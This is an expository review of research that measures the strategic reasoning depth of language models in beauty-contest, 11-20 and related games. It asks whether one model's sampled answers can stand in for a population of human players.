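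Another problem with comparing GPT-4's 0.25 with the laboratory subjects' 0.87 is that GPT-4's target was 0.8 times the average, while the human subjects' target was two thirds of the average. A depth of 0.25 in GPT-4's game corresponds to an average guess of 47.3, which would be a depth of only 0.14 in the human game. The formula adjusts for the target, but it assumes that a player takes the same number of steps whatever the target is, and Kader and Lee's estimates for the same model vary greatly with the target.

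Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to increase depth. Their software first prompts the model, in separate sessions, to predict what each opponent would do at the level below, then gives it those predictions and prompts it for its own choice. GPT-4's depth was 1.18 with one round of prediction and 1.89 with two, close to the one and two steps that the method builds in. These results show that a measured depth can depend on the software around a model as much as on the model itself.

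The choice of starting point can matter more than the averaging. *Strategic Interactions between Large Language Models-based Agents in Beauty Contests* (Lu, 2024) analysed 150 one-shot games among models of that time, with an upper limit that varied between games. Rescaled to a range of 0 to 100, GPT-4's guesses had a large peak near 44 and a smaller one near 33. The smaller peak fits one step down from 50, while the larger fits two steps down from 100, which a player reaches by ruling out numbers that can't win. GPT-4's average of 41.1 lies between these peaks and gives a depth of 0.49 starting from 50, or 2.19 starting from 100. Across all the models, Lu found average levels between 0 and 1 starting from 50, and between 1 and 2.5 starting from 100.

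In Lu's analysis, each language model has one average level and can stand for one kind of person, so the population consists of several models playing together. Kader and Lee instead treat one model's answers as the whole population.

### A single agent with a mixture of levels

*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a third arrangement, in which one agent is a weighted mixture of levels 0 to 3. In its level-k version, level 0 picks any action with equal probability, and each higher level sometimes mistakenly picks an action other than its best response. The formula is the same weighted sum as for a population, but the weights describe how one agent divides its choices among the levels. The agent's score is the mean level under these weights.

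Liu and colleagues fitted this model to choices in 15 games, including the prisoner's dilemma and 11 games with randomly generated payoffs. Pairs of language models played each game for 30 rounds. The baseline prompt listed the payoffs and asked for a number with no explanation. In a second condition, the models discussed the game with an adviser (another session of the same model), and in a third they saw a record of earlier rounds.

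| Model | Level-k fit | Poisson fit | Level-k fit with adviser | Level-k fit with memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 | 0.57 | 1.09 |
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 | 0.60 | 1.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 1.15 |

The ranking of the models depends on which version is fitted. Llama 3.1 70B has the highest baseline mean in the level-k version but falls well behind GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the Poisson version.

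Liu and colleagues report that each model's mean level varied little from one opponent to another, with variances below 0.1, and conclude that the models reason consistently. But this variance only measures how much the mean changes between opponents, so an agent that constantly switched between levels 0 and 3 in the same proportions would also have a variance near zero. The variance also couldn't be large in the baseline condition, because the prompt didn't identify the opponent or show any of its moves. Apart from sampling variation, a model should give the same distribution of answers against every opponent.

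The scores also mix reasoning depth with preferences. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating is never a best response, so a cooperative choice can only come from level 0 or from a mistake. Liu and colleagues suggest that the adviser lowered most scores by making play more cooperative. If so, the models may have reasoned as deeply as before but with different preferences, like the cooperating models that received a lambda of 0 under Pechon-Elkins and Chun's method. Memory raised every score, but a model can look more strategic by responding to the opponent's last move, without working out how the opponent thinks.

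### Newer models at a required depth

In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, Zhang and Sarkar (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B. They told each model how deeply its opponent reasons and checked whether it went exactly one step further, for required depths from 1 to 10. They did not fit the answers as a population of levels.

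To do this, Zhang and Sarkar needed games in which every depth leads to a different action. Many games don't meet this condition, including a negotiation over how to divide a pool of items, which they simplify from one that Zhang, Mao and colleagues used. The best response to any claim in this game is to claim everything else. A level-1 player therefore takes what a level-0 player leaves. A level-2 player takes what the level-1 player leaves, which is the level-0 claim again, so no analysis of the choices could distinguish level 0 from level 2.

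One of Zhang and Sarkar's replacements is a version of the 11-20 game in which players request between 50 and 70. Asking for exactly two less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24, and asking for one less earns 8. The requests therefore fall by two per level, from 70 at level 0 to 50 at level 10, so a model can't just repeat the published solution.

When told the opponent's depth, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek made the correct request in 89% to 91% of trials in this game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 49%, but its request was within one level of the correct one in 99%. Beyond level 4, it tended to stop one step short. Zhang and Sarkar checked the steps it wrote out and found that the individual best responses were mostly correct but the number of steps was wrong.

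These percentages affect how to interpret estimates of tau or of a typical level, but they are not such estimates themselves, because the prompt sets the depth. A model that can carry out nine or ten steps on request may still answer at level 1 or 2 when it assumes its opponents are ordinary people. A low fitted level may then reflect that assumption rather than a limit on how far the model can reason.

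In another condition, the models had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past choices, which Zhang and Sarkar generated with some noise. When the required depth was 10 and the noise was lowest, the models usually recognised that the opponent was aiming for 52, which makes 50 the correct request in the level-k model. But in 64 of 80 trials they asked for 70, which Zhang and Sarkar describe as falling back to the level-0 default.

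The safe request was probably a sensible choice. With the noise formula that Zhang and Sarkar used, this opponent asks for 52 only about 76% of the time, so asking for 50 earns an average of 50 + 0.76 × 24 ≈ 68, less than the guaranteed 70. At a required depth of 9, the same calculation gives about 72 for the level-k answer of 52, which is better than the safe request. The models therefore switched to the safe request at the depth where undercutting began to earn less, but a fit that infers levels from requests would still have counted those 64 answers as level 0.

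## Which data could separate one noisy player from a mixture of levels?

With only one answer per session, you can't tell whether the answers come from one player who varies or from a population whose members differ. Two answers from the same player can help you tell, because a player with a lasting level would use it both times.

### Two games instead of one

Suppose 100 players each play two games, A and B, and every choice corresponds to either level 1 or level 2. In one scenario, half of the players always reason at level 1 and the other half always at level 2. In the other, every player uses level 1 or level 2 with equal probability, independently in each game.

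| Level in game A / game B | Lasting types (%) | Identical players who mix (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 1 / 2 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 / 1 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 / 2 | 50 | 25 |

Whether players have lasting types or are identical and mix, each game's histogram shows 50% at level 1 and 50% at level 2. But with lasting types, every player has the same level in both games, while only half of the identical players do.

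Players could also favor one level without always using it. If half of them use level 2 for 80% of their choices and the other half for 20%, two choices by the same player will match in level 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. With 100 players, the standard error is about five percentage points, so a researcher could usually tell 68% from 50%.

The general form of the test uses the covariance between the two levels, which is positive when players who are above average in one game tend to be above average in the other. Write m(t) for the average level of a player of type t, and e for the random part of each choice:

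level in A = m(t) + e(A)

level in B = m(t) + e(B)

If the random parts are independent of each other and average zero for every type, they cancel out of the covariance, which leaves

Cov(level in A, level in B) = Var(m(t)).

The covariance across games therefore measures the variance of types. It is 0.25 in the scenario with lasting types, 0.09 in the intermediate case, and 0 for identical players who mix. The variance of levels within a single game is 0.25 in all three cases, so one game isn't enough to tell them apart.

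The covariance between players' levels in two games is more useful than the rate at which those levels agree because it allows for one game being easier for everyone. If every player reasons one step deeper in game B than in game A, no player's two levels match, but the shift doesn't change the covariance. Covariance can still miss stable differences between players. If the people who reason deeply in guessing games aren't the ones who reason deeply in auctions, the covariance between the two could be zero even though everyone has a stable level within each kind of game.

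A positive covariance shows that something lasts, but not that it is depth of reasoning. In the beauty contest, a person who likes low numbers would look like a deep thinker every time. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) designed sixteen two-player guessing games that can rule this out. Each player has her own limits and target, and she earns more the closer her guess is to her target times the other player's guess. In one game, her limits are 100 and 500 and her target is 1.5, while the other player's limits are 100 and 900 and his target is 0.5.

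- At level 1, she expects a random guess averaging 500, aims for 750, and has to settle for her upper limit of 500.
- At level 2, she expects him to guess half of her own random average of 300, which is 150, so she guesses 225.

The same game also appears with the roles swapped, where a level-1 player guesses 150 and a level-2 player guesses 250. The deeper thinker therefore guesses lower in the original role but higher in the swapped one. Someone who just prefers low numbers would choose 225 in the original role, which corresponds to level 2, and 150 in the swapped role, which corresponds to level 1.

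### What can link two answers from a language model?

In a human experiment, the two choices are linked because the same person makes both. If a language model plays game A in 100 fresh sessions and game B in another 100, nothing links a particular answer in A to one in B. Every session uses the same model, so the model can't make some sessions consistently deeper than others, and no type can persist between fresh sessions with the same prompt. A researcher could pair the answers in any order, and the expected covariance would be zero.

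This argument is based on how sampling works rather than on experimental results, and it assumes that the sessions are identical apart from random sampling, which isn't guaranteed. Zhang and Sarkar accessed their models through a service that could send consecutive requests to different providers. If two providers ran slightly different versions of a model, the version would behave like a type.

A reasoning level can last only if something carries it from one choice to the next. This could be the text within a session, the model version, or part of the prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a particular kind of person.

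Prompts can have large effects. *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) used a two-player beauty contest, where a guess of 0 can't lose. With a plain prompt, Claude Sonnet 3.7 guessed 0 in 2% of its answers. When the prompt also told it to consider what kind of situation this was, what kind of person it was, and what such a person should do, the share rose to 52%. Adding a student or expert profile to the same instructions lowered it to 10% or 11%. Agents with expert profiles generally guessed 0 more often than those with student profiles. Among humans, 38% of experts and 12% of students guessed 0.

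A researcher could run the linked-choice test on personas by writing 50 of them and having each one play games A and B in separate fresh sessions, so that no answer could influence another. A positive covariance across personas would show that they have lasting levels. But the researcher would have created this population by writing the prompts, so the result would not show that the 100 answers to a single prompt also come from a population.

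### How can copying look like a type?

When a language model plays both games in one session, its answer to game A is in the context when it answers game B. It may repeat the number or the method, which would produce a positive covariance even if the first answer was random. The earlier answers could also make the covariance negative. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, most models given a list of their past choices alternated between the options.

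It is debatable whether repeating a method counts as having a type. People also remember how they solved the last problem. But players are supposed to bring their type to the experiment, whereas a model that copies its own first answer acquires its level during the session.

Hiding all the earlier text would stop a language model's earlier answers from affecting its later ones, but it would also make each session a fresh one, so no level could last from game to game. A better design would have the model write down how it expects other people to reason before it sees any game. The researcher would then copy this statement into several separate sessions, each with a different game, so that the answers share the statement but the model never sees one answer while producing another. A positive covariance across statements between answers to different games would show that the statement carries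 a level.

Researchers could also vary the order of the games. If the level lasts from game to game, two games played far apart should be as strongly correlated as two played in a row. If the model mostly copies its latest answer, games played in a row should be more strongly correlated than games played far apart.

A more direct check is to replace the model's earlier answers with level-1 answers in half of the sessions and level-2 answers in the other half. If the later choices follow the planted answers, the apparent type comes from the session history. Games with swapped roles also help, because a model that repeats a number won't stay at the same level, although one that repeats a method will.

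### Sixteen guessing games in a row

Kader and Lee have already collected linked choices from language models. They had each model play Costa-Gomes and Crawford's sixteen games in one session, with its earlier answers in the prompt and no feedback between games. They repeated this 100 times per model. They left out GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which almost always failed test questions about the best response to a given guess. For the others, they fitted the cognitive hierarchy model to each sequence of sixteen guesses separately, then averaged the estimates.

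| Player | Average tau (95% interval) |
| --- | --- |
| o1 | 2.84 (1.78 to 4.08) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking | 1.94 (1.29 to 2.91) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.51 (0.68 to 2.51) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.69 (0.00 to 1.43) |
| Human subjects | 1.78 (0.81 to 3.00) |

The human estimate comes from Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 88 subjects. On average, o1 reasoned roughly one step deeper than these subjects, although the intervals overlap a lot.

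These averages don't show whether a level lasts through a sequence. Average shares of 50% for each level could come from fifty sequences played entirely at level 1 and fifty played entirely at level 2, or from 100 sequences that each switch evenly between the two levels. An average tau of 2.84 could come from 100 similar sequences, or from many with low estimates and a few with very high ones.

The formula that Kader and Lee fitted also allows a player to change level in every game. If h(k, r) is the probability that a level-k player makes the observed guess in game r, the log-likelihood of a sequence is

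log L = Σ_r log [ Σ_k s(k) · h(k, r) ]

For a player who keeps one level throughout, the sum over levels has to come outside the product over games:

log L = log [ Σ_k s(k) · Π_r h(k, r) ]

If the shares s(k) are the same for all sequences, the two formulas give very different probabilities. Suppose half of the weight is on level 1, half is on level 2, and there are no errors. A sequence that stays at level 1 for all sixteen games then has a probability of 1/2 under the lasting-level formula and 1 in 65,536 under the formula that lets the level change. But a researcher who fits the shares to each sequence separately, as Kader and Lee did, can put all the weight on level 1 in both formulas, and they then fit that sequence equally well.

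The separate estimates could still help distinguish the two cases before averaging. If identical players each chose between levels 1 and 2 with equal probability, the share of level-2 choices would vary across sequences by chance, with a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points. If half the players always used level 1 and the other half always used level 2, the standard deviation would be 50 points.

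In five of the sixteen games, a level-2 player makes the same guess as a player who follows the equilibrium, and Kader and Lee's fit counts these guesses as equilibrium play. A player who stayed at level 2 throughout would therefore get estimated shares of about 69% level 2 and 31% equilibrium, and would look like a mixture. Researchers should compare the guesses with each level's predictions for all sixteen games instead of relying on the shares. Kader and Lee have published their data, so others could make this comparison.

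A positive result could still come from copying. Kader and Lee told the models that the rounds were independent, but the models could copy their earlier answers, and the games always came in the same order. o1 made more equilibrium guesses than the human subjects in each of the first eleven games but in only one of the last five. The later games may be harder for o1, or the growing history may have changed how it played. Because the order was fixed, the results can't separate these two explanations.

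### Do people keep the same level?

The population reading depends on people having lasting levels, but the evidence for this is mixed. Costa-Gomes and Crawford tried to assign each subject to a type using all sixteen games, but 33 of the 88 subjects remained unclassified, as Hahn and colleagues point out. These people may have followed a steady rule that wasn't among the types considered, or no steady rule.

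In Hahn and colleagues' own experiment, with six target fractions from 0.3 to 1, only about a quarter of the 106 players made guesses that could have come from step-by-step reasoning. Most players got the starting point right: for an estimated 87%, the guesses headed towards 0 as the fraction fell to 0. But step-by-step guesses should also rise faster and faster as the fraction increases, and only about 30% of those players made guesses that did. (A level-2 player who starts from 50, for example, guesses 50 times the square of the fraction.)

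Their design made it easy for players to be consistent, because they entered all six guesses on one screen, saw them on a graph, and could revise them before submitting. Some of the regularity had nothing to do with levels. Many players copied the example guesses for 0.3 and 0.4 from the instruction video, and some seem to have continued by adding the same amount each time. Human subjects can extend a pattern in the instructions much as a language model might extend its own earlier answers.

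Coricelli and Nagel (2009) also collected several guesses per person without feedback. According to Hahn and colleagues, Coricelli and Nagel classified 7 of their 20 participants as reasoning more than one step, and found that the estimated level correlated with activity in the brain's medial prefrontal cortex. This suggests that a level estimated from several choices reflects something about the person, at least within one kind of game.

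Levels may not carry over to other kinds of games. Kader and Lee cite *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015) as showing that people's strategic reasoning can differ across games. Zhang and Sarkar cite it for differences that come from the game's structure and incentives.

If people's levels don't last, the population reading is harder to defend for people too. A cognitive hierarchy fit could still describe the choices in a game accurately, but s(k) would be the share of choices made at level k, not the share of people who think at level k. Each person would then have a distribution over levels, as a language model does. That distribution could still differ from person to person, whereas fresh sessions with the same prompt all share one.

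### Games in which every level leads to a different choice

A linked-choice test needs games that measure levels accurately, because misclassified choices can hide a lasting type. Zhang and Sarkar require every level to lead to a different action, which they call level-K distinguishability. A game with a limited number of whole-number actions can meet this requirement only up to some depth K, because higher levels must eventually repeat an action.

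In many such games, a model can find the right answer without reasoning about the other players. If each level's answer is two less than the one before, a model can work out the first step and then keep subtracting two. Zhang and Sarkar designed a game called Ring 11–20 to detect this. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20 and earns that amount. A player earns a bonus of 10 if her number is exactly 3 less than her left neighbour's, and a bonus of 3 if it is exactly 7 more than her right neighbour's.

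Level-0 players choose 20, and the next levels choose 17, 14 and 11. If both neighbours choose 11, going down to 8 pays 8 + 10 = 18, but going up to 18 pays 18 + 3 = 21. The full sequence from level 0 to level 9 is

20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

and level 10 returns to 20. A model that just keeps subtracting 3 gets the wrong answer from level 4 onwards.

When the prompt gave the neighbours' level, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen 3.6 27B chose the right number in 86% to 87% of trials, Gemma 4 31B in 71% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41%. Claude was within one level of the right answer in 98% of trials. DeepSeek and Qwen did almost as well as in the modified 11-20 game, where subtraction is enough, so they were probably doing more than extending a pattern. Because the prompt sets the depth here, a linked-choice test using these games would have to leave out the description of the opponent and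 have the same persona play every game.

Games that separate the levels perfectly can still give the wrong level if the player expects others to make mistakes. When Zhang and Sarkar's models had to infer an opponent's level from its noisy past choices, their accuracy varied greatly between games. The table shows the range across the four models when the noise was lowest.

| Game | Right level (%) | Within one level (%) |
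| --- | --- | --- |
| Modified 11-20 | 81 to 91 | 81 to 91 |
| Ring 11–20 | 55 to 66 | 56 to 71 |
| All-pay auction | 10 to 18 | 78 to 90 |
| Nash demand game | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 6 |

In the all-pay auction, two players bid from 0 to 10, both pay their bids, and the higher bidder wins 12. If they tie, each receives 6. A level-0 player bids 0 and each further level bids one more, so a level-4 player bids 4 and the best reply is 5. But under Zhang and Sarkar's noise formula, a level-4 opponent bids 4 only about 63% of the time and bids more than 4 about 37% of the time. Against these bids, 5 earns an average of 4.0 and 6 earns 4.9. A model that bid 6 would therefore be making the better choice, but the scoring would place it one level too deep.

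The gap is larger in the Nash demand game, where two players each demand part of a prize of 20. If the demands add up to more than 20, the player who demanded less gets 80% of her demand and the other gets nothing. Against a level-3 opponent, who usually demands 17, only a demand of 16 is scored as correct. With the same noise formula, a demand of 16 earns 5.7 on average, while 13, which is scored as level 7, earns 9.4.

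The models may therefore have responded better to the histories than their accuracy suggests. A player who always allows for mistakes could appear one level too deep in the auction and three levels too deep in the demand game. Her measured levels would then differ even though she reasoned the same way in both games.

### What do reasoning traces add?

Reasoning traces can help show why a language model's answers vary. Suppose a model asks for 19 in some sessions of the 11-20 game and for 18 in others. If the model predicts in every trace that its opponent will ask for 20, the requests for 18 look like noise in the choice. If it predicts in the traces ending in 18 that its opponent will ask for 19, its belief varies between sessions, as it would in a population of levels.

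Zhang and Sarkar had Claude Opus 4.8 read each trace without the final answer and extract the opponent's predicted action. They then compared the level implied by this prediction with the level of the model's own action. When the prompt gave the opponent's level, the two matched closely at almost every depth for all four models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, tended to stop one step short in both its predictions and its actions.

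This agreement is probably somewhat overstated. Zhang and Sarkar counted only the trials in which both levels were clear, and confused traces are more likely to be unclear. They also used only one model to read the traces. And a match doesn't prove that the prediction caused the action. Zhang and Sarkar cite earlier studies in which models acted on features of the prompt that their explanations never mentioned.

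In some of the trials with past choices, the models' actions did not match their predictions. When the opponent had chosen at random, the models usually described the opponent correctly, but then continued reasoning for several more steps and acted at a much higher level. A researcher who had only the traces would have assigned these models a different level than one who had only the actions.

Zhang and Sarkar also looked for traces that describe the opponent as thinking about the model's own choice. Each model was more accurate in trials with such a trace.

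| Model | Accuracy without such a description (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Traces that contain it (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 10 | 21 | 66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 | 21 | 39 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 12 | 30 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 40 | 6 |

They conclude that thinking about the opponent's reasoning improves performance, and that models that do it more often perform better. Their figures don't support the second claim. Claude's traces described the opponent's reasoning least often, yet its overall accuracy comes to about 21%, compared with 17% to 18% for the other three models, when accuracy with and without such descriptions is weighted by how often each kind of trace occurred. Even within one model, the descriptions may have been more common in easier trials, which would raise accuracy whether or not the reasoning helped.

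Traces can also show that a model is recalling a published answer. In one of Trencsenyi and colleagues' setups, Claude Haiku 3.5 often guessed 33 or 22, the textbook answers for levels 1 and 2. The researchers read a random sample of its reasoning, and the prompt appeared to have led the model to the game theory literature. Without the traces, a histogram with peaks at those two numbers would look like good evidence for a population of levels.

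A reasoning trace, even an accurate one, describes only one session. If 60 of 100 traces predict a random opponent and 40 predict a level-1 opponent, the model's beliefs vary between sessions, but each new session has the same 60% chance of predicting a random opponent, regardless of what happened in the last one. A researcher could test whether the stated belief affects the choice by changing only the sentence that predicts the opponent's action, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether its answer moves by one level.

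## Does the spread of one model's answers match the spread among people?

Even without linked choices, researchers can compare the histogram of a language model's choices with a human one. If the model's sessions behave like different people, 100 draws should vary about as much as 100 people's choices, with peaks in the same places. A match would not settle whether the model is one player or a population. But if the draws leave out most of the reasoning levels that people use, they are a poor substitute for a group of people, whatever produced them.

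A model's answers can have the same average and standard deviation as people's answers and still be distributed differently. Suppose half of a group guesses 50 in the beauty contest and the other half guesses 22.2. The average is 36.1 and the standard deviation is 13.9. A single player who aims for 36.1 with normally distributed errors could have the same average and standard deviation, but about 59% of her guesses would fall between 25 and 48, where the group has none.

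### Does a higher temperature add levels?

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tried to reproduce the human spread by changing a model's settings. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, each with and without training to follow instructions. Teo also varied the temperature (five values from 0.2 to 1.3), the degree of compression (two) and the wording of the prompt (three), for a total of 360 combinations. The models played a beauty contest, with 30 draws per combination, and a public goods game, in which players decide how much to give to a shared pot.

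In the beauty contest, at a temperature of 0.7, each model's guesses concentrated at one or two points, while those of Nagel's subjects spread over several. The largest model guessed 44.44, two steps down from 100, at every temperature, with a standard deviation of about 0.0014. Teo argues that raising the temperature only widens a peak around one level and can't produce answers at several levels at once. On this view, temperature adds noise to one player's decisions, while the human spread comes from differences between people.

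Teo's measure of relative dispersion was 0.109 for a single combination of settings and 0.200 for people. Pooling combinations raised it to 0.179, closing about three quarters of the gap.

The claim about temperature is too strong as a general rule. Some of Teo's models had two peaks, although the discussion describes them as having one. A higher temperature can also produce answers at other levels if the model already assigns those levels some probability, as the model in the first section's invented example did for the guess of 22. The largest Qwen model evidently assigned them almost none.

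Thirty draws are enough to find the main peaks but not to measure small ones. An answer with a 5% probability has a 21% chance of never appearing in 30 draws. Teo's paper is a working draft by a single author, and the models are small and old by 2026 standards. The human guesses come from published summaries, so Teo could compare only the overall spread and the position of the peaks. Still, larger studies also found that a single prompt and model give a narrow histogram.

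### Why the public goods game says little about levels

Teo's other game has four players, who each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds. Every token contributed to the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group gains 0.6 tokens while the contributor loses 0.6. A player who cares only about her own earnings gives nothing, whatever she expects from the others, so every level from 1 upwards makes the same choice. People do contribute different amounts, but differences in depth of reasoning can't explain this in the level-k model. Differences in willingness to cooperate are a more likely explanation.

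Teo compared the models with 96 people in St. Gallen using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the shares of two groups at or below any given contribution. It runs from 0 for identical histograms to 1 for histograms that don't overlap. The average distance was between 0.40 and 0.52 at every model size. Two groups of 96 people from the same population would typically differ by only about 0.12.

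A large distance can come from a difference in averages, even if the models' answers vary as much as people's. Two bell curves of equal width whose averages are one standard deviation apart have a distance of 0.38. Teo averaged the distance over all ten rounds, during which people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round while the models' rose by 0.13 to 0.24. Part of the distance must come from these opposite trends. Each figure is also an average over about 60 combinations of settings, so it doesn't show how closely the best combination matched people.

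Teo measures depth in the public goods game by how much a model raises its contribution when the prompt says that the others contribute more. On this measure, the 32-billion-parameter model was the deepest of its family. Its contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, close to the usual 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. Yet its guess of 44.44 in the beauty contest is shallower than level 1. Matching the others' contributions isn't a best response for a player who wants to earn more, so the two games probably don't measure the same ability.

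### Can a histogram be wide for the wrong reasons?

An older experiment with the 11-20 game shows that a model's answers can vary more than people's without resembling them. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, ran the game in 1,000 fresh sessions for each of eight models and compared the answers with those of Arad and Rubinstein's 108 students. The models are from early 2024, so the results are dated, but the problem is not specific to those models.

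The last column of the table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the students' answers, which is 0 for identical histograms and 0.69 for histograms with no overlap. The first two rows follow from the students' data and the rules of the game.

| Player | Average request | Standard deviation | Divergence from students |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Students | about 17 | about 2 | 0 |
| Random choice from 11 to 20 | 15.5 | 2.87 | about 0.14 |
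| GPT-4 | 19.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 19.01 | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 19.99 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| GPT-3.5 | 15.51 | 2.57 | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5 in the role of a human player | 15.27 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o after training on the students' answers | 17.42 | 1.45 | 0.01 |

Except for GPT-3.5, the advanced models nearly always asked for 20 or 19, while most students asked for 18 or 17. Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 gave about the same results.

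GPT-3.5's requests covered every level and varied more than the students' did, as they might if the model contained a population of reasoners at least as diverse as the human one. But their divergence from the students' requests was almost as large as that of GPT-4, which gave the same answer every time, and three times as large as that of a player who picks at random. GPT-3.5's most common requests did not match the students'. TheSums 12, 15, 16 and 19 each made up more than 10% of its requests, but 17 and 18 did not.

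Many of the explanations Gao and colleagues collected for these choices got the rules wrong. In one, GPT-3.5 asked for 12 because it would get 32 shekels if the other player asked for 13, and called this the maximum possible amount, although a player who asks for 19 can get 39. A population fit would count this answer as level 8. GPT-3.5's average request corresponds to a mean level of 4.5, compared with about 3 for the students, so the population reading would count its misunderstandings as deeper reasoning than the students'. The explanations may not show what produced each answer, but they give no evidence of eight steps of reasoning.

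GPT-3.5's variety also disappeared when Gao and colleagues switched to the costless version of the game, where its answer was 19 in every session. The students' choices did not change significantly. If half of a human group reasoned at level 4 or deeper, making deep undercutting cheaper would be unlikely to make all of them stop at level 1. GPT-3.5's spread also changed over time. When Gao and colleagues repeated the ordinary game in October 2024, the standard deviation had fallen from 2.57 to 1.66, below the students'.

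### What does pooling add?

To get more variety, a researcher can draw answers from several models or prompts and combine them. If each version contributes equally, the variance of the pooled answers has two parts:

variance of all answers = average variance within versions + variance of the versions' averages

Temperature changes how much each version's answers vary, while pooling answers from several versions adds the differences between them. If one version always guesses 33 and another always guesses 22, the pooled histogram has two peaks even though neither version varies. A version may reason at the same level from one game to the next, but researchers still have to test whether it does.

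Differences between versions may have nothing to do with reasoning. At 3 billion parameters, Teo's model guessed about 0.9 when compressed to 4 bits per parameter and about 44.5 when compressed to 8 bits. A researcher who pooled guesses from both versions would seem to find one group near the equilibrium and another near level 0, but the groups would differ only in how the software stored the model.

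Translating the instructions can have a similar effect. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4 always asked for 19 when the instructions were in English and almost always asked for 20 when they were in Chinese. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the English, Chinese, Spanish and German versions would produce a population with about 29% at level 0 and 71% at level 1, even though the model and the rules were the same throughout.

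Pooling models from different companies can supply missing levels only if some model's answers include them. The models in the table would add many requests for 19 and 20 but few for 17 and 18. A researcher could give more weight to models that produced 17, but would then be choosing the weights to fit the human histogram that the pool was supposed to predict.

### Do personas help?

Many researchers add personas to their prompts to get more variety. Gao and colleagues recruited 143 people in the United States to play the 11-20 game and recorded their age, gender, income, education, religion and other details. They then prompted the models with each person's details. This did not make the models' answers more varied or more like those of the people described. A simpler instruction, to play as a human, reduced the standard deviation of GPT-3.5's answers from 2.57 to 0.98.

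Personal details such as age or religion may have had little effect because they do little to predict how someone plays this game. A model would have to learn from its training data how age or religion affects undercutting, if either does. Example answers had a much larger effect. When the prompt contained three worked answers from 18 to 20, or three from 11 to 13, the models' requests mostly clustered around the examples.

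Gao and colleagues came close to the human histogram by fine-tuning GPT-4o on the students' choices and explanations. This was the only version their test could not distinguish from the students. Because it was trained on the same answers it was compared with, the match doesn't show that it could predict the choices of another group or in another game. They also tried Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on data from many psychology experiments. Its answers varied, but they diverged from the students' answers by 0.20, more than the 0.14 for random choice.

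### Types that stay the same across games

*Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (Jackson, Manning and colleagues, 2026) describes people by five traits more directly relevant to games, namely altruism, fairness, risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust. A type vector is a list of scores for these traits, such as "Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", which goes into the prompt before the rules of a game. With five possible scores for each trait, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 types. The same scores can precede the rules of any game, so a type can carry over from one game to the next.

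Jackson and colleagues' human data consist of 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people, mostly in classrooms, in ten roles from well-known games such as the beauty contest. Without a type vector, GPT-4.1 usually concentrated its choices on one or two points, much as the older models did. The researchers then mixed the types in the proportions that best reproduced the human histogram. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough to bring the histograms for most roles close to the human ones. The beauty contest was the clearest exception. Using all five traits reduced the distance from people by 84%, but the remaining difference was larger than chance would explain.

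These histograms are weak evidence for the types because Jackson and colleagues chose the proportions separately for each game. They could use mostly strategic types for the beauty contest and mostly unstrategic ones for the public goods game, even though the same population of people played both. This freedom makes the histograms easier to match, as it does in a level-k model when the share of players at each level is fitted to the data.

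They also assigned a single type to each of 1,734 people who had played at least five roles. They measured the average difference between a person's choices and the choices the model made as that type, as a share of the range of possible choices. For the median person, this error was 28.8% without a type and 13.2% with the best single trait. With up to five traits, they could match most people to within 10%, but no type came that close for 448 people (26%).

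A good match can be misleading because each person made only about five choices on average, and the procedure could search thousands of types for one that happened to fit those choices. To check how much the meaning of the traits mattered, Jackson and colleagues also tried irrelevant ones, such as how much milk a person takes in coffee and their interest in the shapes of clouds. The best single irrelevant trait also improved the fit substantially, because any trait that changes the model's answers gives the procedure more answers to choose from. Adding more irrelevant traits helped much less, and the economic traits fitted better overall.

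A stronger test is to predict a choice that was not used to select the type. For each person, Jackson and colleagues left out one game, chose the type that best matched the person's choices in the other games, and used it to predict the missing choice. They compared the errors with those of a machine-learning program that had data on how other people played the missing game.

| Prediction | Error relative to the program |
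| --- | --- |
| Machine-learning program | 1.00 |
| Person's type vector | 1.11 |
| Choice of a randomly selected person | 1.43 |
| Random number from the range | 1.73 |

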